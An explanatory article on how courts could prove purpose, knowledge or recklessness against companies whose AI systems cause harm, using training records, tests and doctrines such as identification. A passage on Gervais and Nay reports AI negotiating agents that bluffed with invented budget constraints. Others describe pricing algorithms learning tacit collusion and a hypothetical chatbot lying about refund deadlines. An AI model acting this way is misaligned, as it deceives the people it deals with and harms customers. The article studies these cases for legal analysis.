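# Inferring intent behind AI behaviour from training, policies and deployment decisions

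## What has to be proved: mental states, companies and AI systems

Inferring intent behind AI behaviour means using a company's records to work out what it was trying to achieve and what it knew when its AI system did harm. Many legal rules require a prosecutor or claimant to prove both a harmful act and a mental state (*mens rea*), such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. With a human defendant, judges and juries infer the mental state from what the person said and did. A company has no mind to examine in this way, and its AI system may produce text that none of its staff expected. The evidence therefore comes from how the company trained the system, what instructions employees gave it, what they found in tests and how they decided to release it.

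*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows the difficulty. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's answer accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and the filing never mentioned him, as Thyagarajan reported in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. No OpenAI employee had written the accusation or wanted it, and Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

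Cason gave three reasons. Riehl could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, and Walters had suffered no recoverable damage. Her remaining reason was about fault, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes that part of the order at length. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce false statements. Cason answered that this theory would make a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability (liability without fault).

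As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably spreading a falsehood; it did not require spite. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn argued that he had no such evidence, and an expert for the company testified that it had gone to great lengths to reduce errors of this kind. Walters did not try to rebut the expert. The case therefore leaves open whether a claimant could prove actual malice using the company's own test results.

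### Four mental states

The usual American list of mental states comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute drew up in 1962 and many states have copied in part. The list, in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, runs from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. To see how they differ, suppose an airline's chatbot tells customers that the deadline for a refund has passed when it has not.

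- Purpose: managers instruct the chatbot to give the false deadline because they want to pay fewer refunds. Deceiving customers is their "conscious object".
- Knowledge: managers would rather the chatbot got it right, but they have seen that it gives the false deadline to nearly everyone who asks in French, and they leave it online. They are aware that the result is "practically certain".
- Recklessness: in trials the false deadline comes up in one conversation out of fifty. An engineer reports that a fix would take a week. Managers launch without it to catch the holiday trade.
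- Negligence: nobody at the airline tried a refund question before launch, so nobody noticed the problem, though a careful airline would have.

Proof of a higher mental state always satisfies a rule that requires a lower one. If a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code by default requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. The boundary between recklessness and negligence is therefore especially important. A reckless defendant saw the risk and went ahead, while a negligent defendant should have seen it but did not.

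Negligence is easier to prove in civil courts than under the Code, which requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. An ordinary civil claim requires only a failure to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) applies this civil standard to people who build models. They could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, though nobody would expect them to have adopted the latest research. Following industry practice would not protect them if the whole industry lagged behind acceptable precautions. This last point is in tension with *Walters*, where the judge gave weight to testimony that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading". According to the post on Eric Goldman's blog, a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard against which a court then measures it.

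### The elements of recklessness

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The risk must be substantial, there must be no good reason for taking it, and the person must be aware of it. Ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation, given what the defendant knew. Oregon is one of the states whose law uses nearly the same wording, as the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) shows.

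English law has a shorter test, without the word "substantial", from the House of Lords' decision in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a plastic bin, and the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread, according to the law report in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*. The Lords held that the prosecution must prove the defendant was actually aware of the risk. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Criminal Damage* defines defendants as reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when that is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The test applies to criminal damage and, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness in common law countries, to non-fatal offences against the person.

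Section 5.4 of Australia's federal Criminal Code follows the American model but does not separately require a gross deviation. The defendant must be aware of a "substantial risk", and taking it must be unjustifiable given what the defendant knew. The official commentary, the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, acknowledges that "substantial" is vague and suggests that the drafters chose the word for that reason. It makes clear that a risk can be substantial without being more likely than not, and that the test is how the risk would have looked to a reasonable observer at the time, without knowledge of the outcome.

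Substantial risk is hard to assess for large AI services. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation per million, the danger to any one user is remote, but at 50 million conversations a day the company should expect about fifty dangerous answers daily. None of the three definitions specifies whether courts should assess the risk per user or across the whole service. If they assess it across the whole service, almost any large release carries a substantial risk of some harm, and the company could hardly deny knowing it. Cason rejected an argument of this kind, although she was dealing with defamation and negligence. It is therefore more promising to ask how specific the company's awareness was and what reason it had for going ahead.

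The Australian commentary treats the fact that a risk was obvious or well known as evidence that the defendant thought of it, not proof. It gives the example of a motorist who causes an explosion by lighting a cigarette while filling the car with petrol. The most likely explanation is that the motorist was not thinking at all, which is negligence at most. By the same reasoning, a claimant who shows that every AI researcher knew of a danger has not yet shown that the company being sued had it in mind when it released the product.

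Surgery is the standard example of a risk taken for good reason. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter as saying that someone serving a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. The Australian commentary found no reported case in which a defendant had escaped a charge of recklessness by justifying the risk, mainly because prosecutors do not bring such cases. AI developers would probably try this defence, and they could truthfully say that their products are useful to very many people. But the usefulness of a chatbot as a whole does not justify leaving out a cheap safeguard.

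Criminal convictions on this basis are rare. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, reviews the closest precedents. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money. The jury acquitted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver. The contrasting case, which involved no technology, was that of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. California's Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering another person's life could support a murder conviction. The guide concludes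 that criminal liability would probably become a realistic prospect only if a developer received repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm and then refused a workable safeguard. This may be harder to show for a company, because Knoller heard the warnings herself, while a company's warnings may reach one employee and the decision may be made by another.

### Conscious disregard and wilful blindness

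Civil law uses a standard close to recklessness in its rules on punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish a defendant. California's rule matters most here because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, the claimant must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil claim. Malice can be an intent to injure, or "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3294*). The state's notes for judges, in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, cite a 1994 decision that conscious disregard is not enough unless the conduct was also despicable. When the defendant is a corporation,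 the fault must lie with an officer, director or managing agent.

Wilful blindness occurs when a person strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code treats someone as knowing a fact if they are aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. If a developer's engineers warn that the training data very likely contains stolen medical records, an executive who cancels the scan that would settle the matter cannot then plead ignorance. If nobody had ever thought of running a scan, the company's failure to find out would be negligence at most. The two cases look alike from outside, so telling them apart requires evidence of why the scan did not happen.

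The Code's rule on wilful blindness has limits when used against AI companies, because it concerns the existence of a particular fact, such as what is in a dataset. It fits less well with a prediction about what a model will do to some future user, where recklessness is the more natural charge.

### Attributing the act, and attributing the state of mind

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into an act and a state of mind, which the Australian Code calls "physical elements" and "fault elements" (Attorney-General's Department, *3.1 Elements*). Proving either against a company requires an attribution rule, which says whose acts or thoughts count as the company's own. The Model Penal Code, for example, defines an "act" as a bodily movement, yet a "person" can be a corporation, which has no body. American law has had an attribution rule for acts since *New York Central* (1909), in which the US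 Supreme Court held a railway company criminally liable for what its employees did within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

That rule is hard to apply to a chatbot's output, because no employee performed the act. Courts have begun to treat the output as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Just Security also discusses, the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich reached a similar decision about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the court called the summaries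 Google's "own statements" and rejected the company's defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). In England the question is still open, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts the identity of the publisher among the hardest problems in the field.

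Alternatively, a court can focus on something people did rather than on the output, such as training the model, releasing it or leaving it online after complaints. Choi favours this approach. He argues that a developer cannot treat its own model as an outside force that breaks the chain of causation; if the system really was that unpredictable, the developer was at fault for releasing it without proper controls. The choice of act also determines when a court must look for the mental state. Nobody at OpenAI had any thought about ChatGPT's sentence about Mark Walters, but people there held meetings and read test results before releasing ChatGPT.

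Attributing an act to a company does not establish the company's state of mind. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which did not require the tribunal to find that anyone at the airline was aware of the error. A claimant who alleges recklessness must prove awareness, and must locate it in a senior individual (the identification doctrine), in the combined knowledge of several employees (aggregation), or in an attitude shown by the company's policies and practices (the corporate culture doctrine). Some writers would first ask whether the AI system can have a purpose of its own.

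### The records

Whichever doctrine applies, the proof is mostly documents from the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A bank that builds its customer service on another company's model is only a deployer.

| Record | What it is | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | The measure that training pushes a model to score well on, such as approval from human raters | The developer; also a deployer that trains the model further for its own use |
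| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before every conversation, which users usually do not see | The developer for its own chatbot; the deployer for a product built on someone else's model |
| Behaviour specification | A document setting out how the developer's models should behave, including what they should refuse | The developer |
| Safety test | A trial of the model for a particular kind of harm, with the prompts, the outputs and the failure rate | The developer, sometimes with outside testers; a careful deployer also tests its own product |
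| Published model report | A public account of a model's abilities, test results and known weaknesses, often called a system card | The developer |
| Incident log | An internal list of harmful outputs and complaints after release, and of what staff did about them | Whoever runs the service; the developer also logs what deployers report to it |

The date on each record matters as much as its content, because recklessness depends on what the company was aware of when it acted. A safety test from before the release can show that a danger was a known failure mode, meaning a kind of harmful behaviour the company had on record before the harm in question. An incident log starts after the release, so it is evidence about the decision to keep the product running. Anyone can read a published report, but claimants usually see internal test results and logs only if a court orders the company to hand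 them over. This is one reason surviving an early motion to dismiss matters so much to them.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over false statements that he says its AI tools made about him. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to have the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The ruling lets the suit continue but does not establish fault. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory of actual malice "sensational"; the theory relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated the chatbot's own maker. Such output is much weaker evidence than anything in the table, because a model that can falsely accuse someone of embezzlement can also make up a confession. Unless the output matches a document or a witness's account, it reveals very little about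 what anyone at the company knew.

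## Does the purpose belong to the system or to the company?

Suppose that customers sue the airline whose chatbot gave the false refund deadline, and their lawyer tells the judge that the chatbot was trying to stop them from claiming. This could mean that the program itself has the goal of reducing refunds, or that people at the airline wanted fewer refunds and built the chatbot to get them. It could also be a figure of speech, as when someone says that a lift wants to go to the ground floor. The judge has to settle which the lawyer means, because each calls for different evidence. A claim about the program needs tests of the program, and a claim about the airline's staff needs their emails and instructions. A figure of speech needs only the chatbot's outputs, but it proves very little about what the program or the staff aimed to do.

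*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a case in which Singapore's Court of Appeal had to make a choice of this kind, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, and its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for when the program had no market data. Nine months later, Quoine briefly lost its own data, treated B2C2's fallback price as the market price, and closed other customers' positions at about 250 times the real price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that B2C2 knew or should have known that the other side was mistaken. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing its program. Nobody could show that the programmer had set out to exploit mistakes, and Quoine's argument failed.

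That approach works when a program does only what somebody wrote it to do. But a language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence about Mark Walters.

### Purpose in things without minds

In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test for purpose that does not require a human-like mind. To adopt the intentional stance towards a thing is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. People who play against a chess program do this all the time. They could in theory work out its next move from the code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and can see a threat to its queen. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts what a thing does, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs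 and desires. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, call the stance a practical necessity with modern AI systems, whose behaviour adapts to feedback and changes with context.

The stance works to some extent even on a thermostat, though, which "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. We also can't use it to infer what the airline's managers wanted, because the chatbot would be just as predictable if they had wanted every customer to get a refund and had botched the training.

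Peter French made a stronger claim in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that a company has reasons of its own because it has an internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who may decide what, and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. For example, three directors might vote to buy a rival firm, one because he hopes for a bonus, one to please the chair and one because he wants to go home. If they followed the board's procedure, and the board paper recommended the purchase as a way into the Canadian market, then entering that market is the company's reason. French and another philosopher, Patricia Werhane, concluded that a company can sometimes bear a moral responsibility that can't be assigned to the individuals involved, even in principle, as Garrett (1989) explains. An obvious weakness of French's account is that companies often don't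 make decisions the way their charts prescribe. This objection applies less to Elise Bant's theory of systems intentionality, which infers a company's state of mind from its actual systems and practices.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more rigorous reason for treating groups as agents. A group's judgments can differ from those of its members even when everyone votes sensibly. For example, a board might have a rule that it will delay a release if the danger is serious and a fix is workable.

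| | Is the danger serious? | Is a fix workable? | Should we delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and applies its rule, it will delay, even though two of the three directors oppose a delay. If it votes directly on the last question, it will release the product. Its minutes may then show majorities for "the danger is serious" and "a fix is workable", which makes the release look reckless. But only Director A believed both, and A voted to delay.

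### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the argument, made by several writers on robots, that if a company can be responsible without a human mind, an AI system could be too. A company consists of people and can act only through them, whereas an AI system has no people in it and, once it is running, acts without them. Many of the reasons for blaming companies depend on the people in them. For example, a fine on a company gives its shareholders a reason to watch the managers more closely, but punishing a program gives its parts no reason to do anything.

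Bhargava and Velasquez's main example is a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer wrote it. The programmer later gives up those beliefs, but the program keeps approving mortgages in the same pattern. They argue that a racist organisation, by contrast, would change if all its members gave up their racist beliefs, because the members would start to remove its racist policies.

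The contrast is less sharp than that. A bank whose staff have all reformed will go on discriminating until somebody checks the mortgage program, but meanwhile people at the bank are paying for the servers and could switch it off. It is also hard to accept that humans play no part in what a chatbot does when its developer monitors and updates it. Even so, showing that companies can have purposes does not show that AI systems can, and anyone who thinks they can must argue for it directly. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan draws a related contrast in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She writes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this, because they act in practice without any legal status.

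Another of Bhargava and Velasquez's examples matters more for evidence. A Mafia boss plans to murder a man at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms mistakes a real gun for a toy and shoots the man dead. The boss wanted the man dead, but he did not commit murder, because his intention did not cause the death. Similarly, a claimant who finds an email in which an executive hopes to get teenagers hooked on a chatbot must still prove that this hope led to something, such as a training objective or a refusal to fix a fault, that produced the harmful conversation.

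### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" for harms that learning machines cause but that seem to be nobody's fault. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), he argued that a manufacturer cannot, even in principle, predict what such a machine will do after it has learned, so the usual grounds for blaming the manufacturer fail. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) describes the legal version of the gap, in which the developer may lack the required mental state, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system cannot have legal duties.

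The gap is narrower than it first appears. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a bad outcome does not come with a fixed amount of blame that somebody must receive, and some harms are accidents. Gervais and Nay note that awareness of a substantial risk can be enough for recklessness even if nobody foresaw exactly how the harm would happen. Choi argues that releasing such an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself negligent. The gap is widest where a rule requires purpose or knowledge, and legal writers disagree about what to do in those cases.

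### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think courts should stop asking whether an AI system really has intentions. Courts use intent to decide questions such as who is bound by a contract or how much blame a defendant deserves, and they have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts to do so. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have looked serious to a reasonable person. On this view, a court may treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one purpose and not for another, and the legal consequences fall on the people and companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay oppose making AI systems legal persons and would not convict them of crimes.

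Gervais and Nay support the argument with two experiments. In one, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and take many steps on its own) had to build a working web server with a login system. As it worked, it faced four kinds of failure: missing software, wrong file permissions, a network port occupied by another program, and corrupted configuration. The order and severity of these failures varied at random over fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never swapped the task for a different one, and it hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were active at once. Gervais and Nay attribute this to small workarounds being useless in those conditions, which led the agent to change its whole approach, for instance by switching to another programming language.

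In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost low, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's were to raise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every session ended in a deal, usually in under half the permitted rounds. The agents bluffed, citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

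Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their experiments tested only some kinds of behaviour in controlled settings, do not represent all AI systems, and do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering.

Another problem with using the server experiment as evidence of a system's own purpose is that the agent persisted in a goal that came from the prompt. The negotiation experiment is better evidence, because nobody had asked for invented budget ceilings. Even so, a court that saw only the transcripts could not tell whether the company behind such a negotiator wanted it to bluff, did not mind, or had never thought about it.

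Gervais and Nay argue that as results like these accumulate, deployers will find it harder to deny knowing about the risk. That is true up to a point, but even well-known published results do not prove that a particular company had the risk in mind.

They propose that courts weigh five factors: how much the system does on its own initiative, whether it persists in a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. The last two may be good reasons to make a company pay, but they have no bearing on whether anyone had a purpose. For example, a mistake is more serious in a hospital than in a game, but that doesn't make it more deliberate.

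### The system as evidence about its makers

Mukherjee and Chang would examine the AI system only for evidence about the people who made it. They use the goals it pursues as evidence of the makers' intent, its capacity to predict outcomes as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of whether they took reasonable care. In their running example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches many smaller programs that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for any copying, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court look instead at what the developer rewarded in training and what safeguards it built.

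The treatment of intent is the most convincing part, because it relies on people's choices. If the developer had rewarded the program for getting round copyright protections, that would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. A goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence if harmful content predictably followed.

A company's foresight is harder to establish. Mukherjee and Chang would hold a developer to "constructive knowledge" of the risks its system had logged, and even those described in the training data. Constructive knowledge is what someone ought to have known, which may be enough for negligence but not for recklessness. A model trained on much of the internet has processed warnings about almost everything, and nobody at the company has read them all. A risk log that the safety team reads every week would be much better evidence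 of what the company foresaw.

Chiappetta and Mahari try to put a number on how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. They would have evaluators score it from 0 to 4 for purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V, starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (T, keeping to a plan over time) and coherence (C), and then take the average:

(P + F + V + T + C) / 5

They estimate that an imaginary assistant which drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, and they suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test, and that a system might behave differently during evaluation. The score may matter less to a court than the design choices behind it, such as the system's memory, the depth of its planning and its freedom to use tools. If a developer gave a companion chatbot a long memory and let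 it start conversations by itself, somebody chose those features and may have written down why.

### A definition of intent for algorithms

Ashton takes the claim about the system literally and asks what it would be for an algorithm to intend something. He bases his definitions on criminal law. Slightly simplified, an agent D directly intends a result x by performing an action a if:

1. D could have performed some other action a′;
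2. D is capable of observing or inferring x;
3. by D's own estimate, a can cause x;
4. either D aims at x or desires it, or there was some a′ that D estimated to be less likely to cause x.

Suppose the airline trained its chatbot to close conversations quickly, and the chatbot can answer a refund request with either a false statement that the deadline has passed (a) or a link to the claim form (a′). The result x is that the customer gives up the claim. The chatbot estimates the probability of x at 0.9 after the false statement and 0.2 after the link, and it makes the false statement. It had an alternative, it can infer whether customers go on to file claims, and it estimates that the statement can make them give up. Condition 4 also holds, because 0.2 is less than 0.9. On Ashton's definition, the chatbot directly intended the customer to give up, although the airline had asked only for short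 conversations.

The second half of condition 4 produces this result, and it is too broad. Suppose a driverless car can take a motorway, where it estimates the chance of a fatal crash at one in ten million, or a back road, where the chance is one in twenty million. If it takes the motorway, all four conditions hold, so the car counts as having directly intended a fatal crash. Any foreseeable risk that the system could have reduced becomes an intended harm, and the difference between purpose and recklessness disappears. Ashton acknowledges the problem, remarking that a very safe car might never leave the garage. He defends the clause by arguing that courts also infer people's aims from what they chose to do.

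His definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects, is tighter. It applies when the agent intends some other result and is almost certain that the side effect will follow from the action, or from the action together with the intended result. Ashton's example is a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb has only a small chance of exploding, so planting it is unlikely to kill the passengers. But if his plan succeeds and the plane explodes, they are certain to die, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

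These definitions depend on the system's own estimates, and Ashton sees this as an advantage over human defendants, because experts can in principle look inside an algorithm. He concedes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so experts would have no estimates to examine. He says intent in the algorithm would not establish intent in the company that owns it, though it might be useful evidence and might make it harder for the company to plead ignorance. Ordinary accomplice law would not help a prosecutor either, because it requires someone else to have committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one.

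### Dropping the question of intent

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a way to avoid these difficulties. Today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do, so a rule that depends on intention might leave their use free of liability. Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone was thinking. The standards would apply to the people who design, deploy and use AI, because they are "the real parties in interest".

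This is probably the best of the four positions for ordinary negligence claims, because the court can examine decisions that humans made without having to argue about machine minds. Some difficulty remains, since negligence also depends on what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because it came about in a new or obscure way, and argues that accepting this would put responsibility in the wrong place.

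Objective standards are not always enough, however, because some legal rules require more than carelessness. Examples are the actual malice that Walters had to prove and the conscious disregard in California's rule on punitive damages, and most serious crimes require at least recklessness. Ayres and Balkin give good reasons for not looking for these mental states in the software, but a claimant who wants punitive damages still has to show that the company had one.

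### An aim that nobody at the company had

A court cannot infer a company's purpose from the apparent purpose of its system, as pricing software shows. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who let pricing algorithms compete in experiments. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

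An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Two online shops sell the same kettle, which costs each shop £10. Each has a program that sets the price every morning and learns by trial and error which prices make the most profit over time. The table gives one shop's daily profit.

| | Rival charges £14 | Rival charges £16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop charges £14 | £360 | £640 |
| Shop charges £16 | £60 | £480 |

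While both shops charge £16, either could make an extra £160 in a day by cutting its price to £14. But if the rival's program then charges £14 for the next two days, the shop earns £360 a day instead of £480, losing £240 over those two days. After enough trials, both programs may settle at £16 and respond to any price cut by cutting their own price.

This is how a cartel behaves. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance and assumed that the programs were trying to keep the price up would predict their behaviour very well. But the owners had asked only for profit, as every shop does, and neither had considered the other's software. The purpose seen in the programs' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that either company had that purpose.

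It does give an investigator a reason to find out when somebody noticed what the software was doing. Suppose that in March a pricing manager at one of the shops sees that neither shop has cut its price since January, works out why, and writes to a colleague, "Leave it running." From then on, at least one person knows about the behaviour and has chosen to let it continue. Whether her knowledge counts as the shop's depends on the attribution rule and, under some rules, on how senior she is.

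## Identification: finding a senior person who had the state of mind

The pricing manager who wrote "Leave it running" knew what the software was doing. Under the identification doctrine, her knowledge counts as the shop's only if she is senior enough for the law to treat her as the shop itself. The House of Lords applied this requirement very strictly in *Tesco v Nattrass*, a case about the price of washing powder.

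### The shop manager who was not Tesco

In September 1969 a poster in the window of a Tesco supermarket in Northwich offered Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling off the usual price. Thomas Coane, a pensioner, could find only packets marked 3s 11d, and the cashier charged him that. The evening before, an assistant had noticed that the reduced packets had run out, filled the shelf with ordinary ones and told nobody. The next morning the shop manager, Mr Clement, wrote "All special offers O.K." in his book without checking the shelf. Magistrates convicted Tesco of advertising a lower price than it charged and fined it £25.

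The offence did not require a guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. The dispute was therefore about whether Clement's carelessness counted as Tesco's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that it did not, and allowed Tesco's appeal.

Lord Reid's reasoning applies equally to offences that do require a guilty mind. He argued that some people act as the company rather than for it, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps a few other superior officers. Subordinates carry out orders and do not act as the company, even if they have some discretion. But the board can delegate part of its management to someone with full discretion to act without instructions, and within that area the delegate's mind is the company's mind. Clement had about 60 staff,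 but above him were a branch inspector who came every week, an area controller, a regional director and the board.

The prosecution's lawyer asked the judges to imagine three supermarkets of equal size in neighbouring towns. The owner runs one, the managing director of a small company runs another, and Tesco owns the third. If all three make the same mistake, only Tesco escapes conviction. Lord Reid replied that Clement was the "opposite number" of the small shopkeeper and that the authorities could have prosecuted him. His reply answers the complaint that nobody would be punished, but it doesn't explain why a company with several hundred shops should be harder to convict than one with a single shop. An MP made much the same objection in the Commons that May, and the minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act (Hansard, 1971).

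The same imbalance would arise among AI developers. The founder of a ten-person start-up probably reads the test results herself, while in a company with thousands of staff the results may go to someone four levels below the board.

### Asking whose knowledge the rule was meant to catch

The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from New Zealand, loosened the doctrine in 1995. Koo, the chief investment officer of a Hong Kong fund manager called Meridian, and his colleague Ng had used money under Meridian's management to help buy 49 per cent of a listed New Zealand company. They were part of a group that wanted access to the company's cash. New Zealand law required investors to give notice once they knew they had a substantial holding in a listed company. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director did not know it had acquired the shares.

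New Zealand's Court of Appeal had ruled against Meridian on the ground that Koo was its "directing mind and will". In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council reached the same result without deciding whether he was. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count. When the usual rules would defeat the purpose of a law, a court has to work out whose knowledge was meant to count under that law. Here it was the knowledge of whoever had bought the shares with the company's authority. Otherwise a company could avoid giving notice as long as its directors ignored what its traders were buying.

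Suppose a law required developers to report within three days any case they knew of in which a model had helped someone plan an attack. On the reasoning in *Meridian*, the knowledge of the engineer who reads the incident log could count as the company's knowledge, because the board might not hear about the case for a month. It is much less clear that the engineer's knowledge would make the company guilty of recklessly causing injury. The UK Supreme Court's judgments in *Bilta v Nazir* (2015) include a statement that attribution depends on the nature and factual context of the claim. This is sensible but makes the result hard to predict.

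*Meridian* did not replace the strict approach in prosecutions for serious crime. When prosecutors charged Barclays over a deal that senior executives arranged, the court required proof that those executives had "entire autonomy" over the deal, including the final sign-off, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. A chief executive who needed the board's approval to release a model would probably fail that test.

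### The senior manager rule

Parliament changed the test in two steps. The first, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, made a company guilty when a senior manager committed one of a list of offences such as fraud. This extended identification to managers below director level (Horder, 2025, *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*). It was of limited use against AI companies because reckless injury is not an economic crime.

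Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed the 2023 rule and removed the list. Since 29 June 2026, if a senior manager commits any UK offence while using authority that they have, or appear to have, the company is guilty of it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. Clement would probably still not qualify, since he ran one of several hundred shops, but his regional director might.

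A company can be liable even if it never authorised the senior manager to commit a crime. The law firm Travers Smith reports that, under the government's notes on the Act, it is enough that the manager had authority to do that type of act. Approving a product launch would often meet that condition. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), who counts as a senior manager depends on real influence over decisions, not job title. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that having had reasonable procedures is no defence for the company. A developer with an excellent safety process is therefore still guilty if a senior manager commits an offence by recklessly overriding it.

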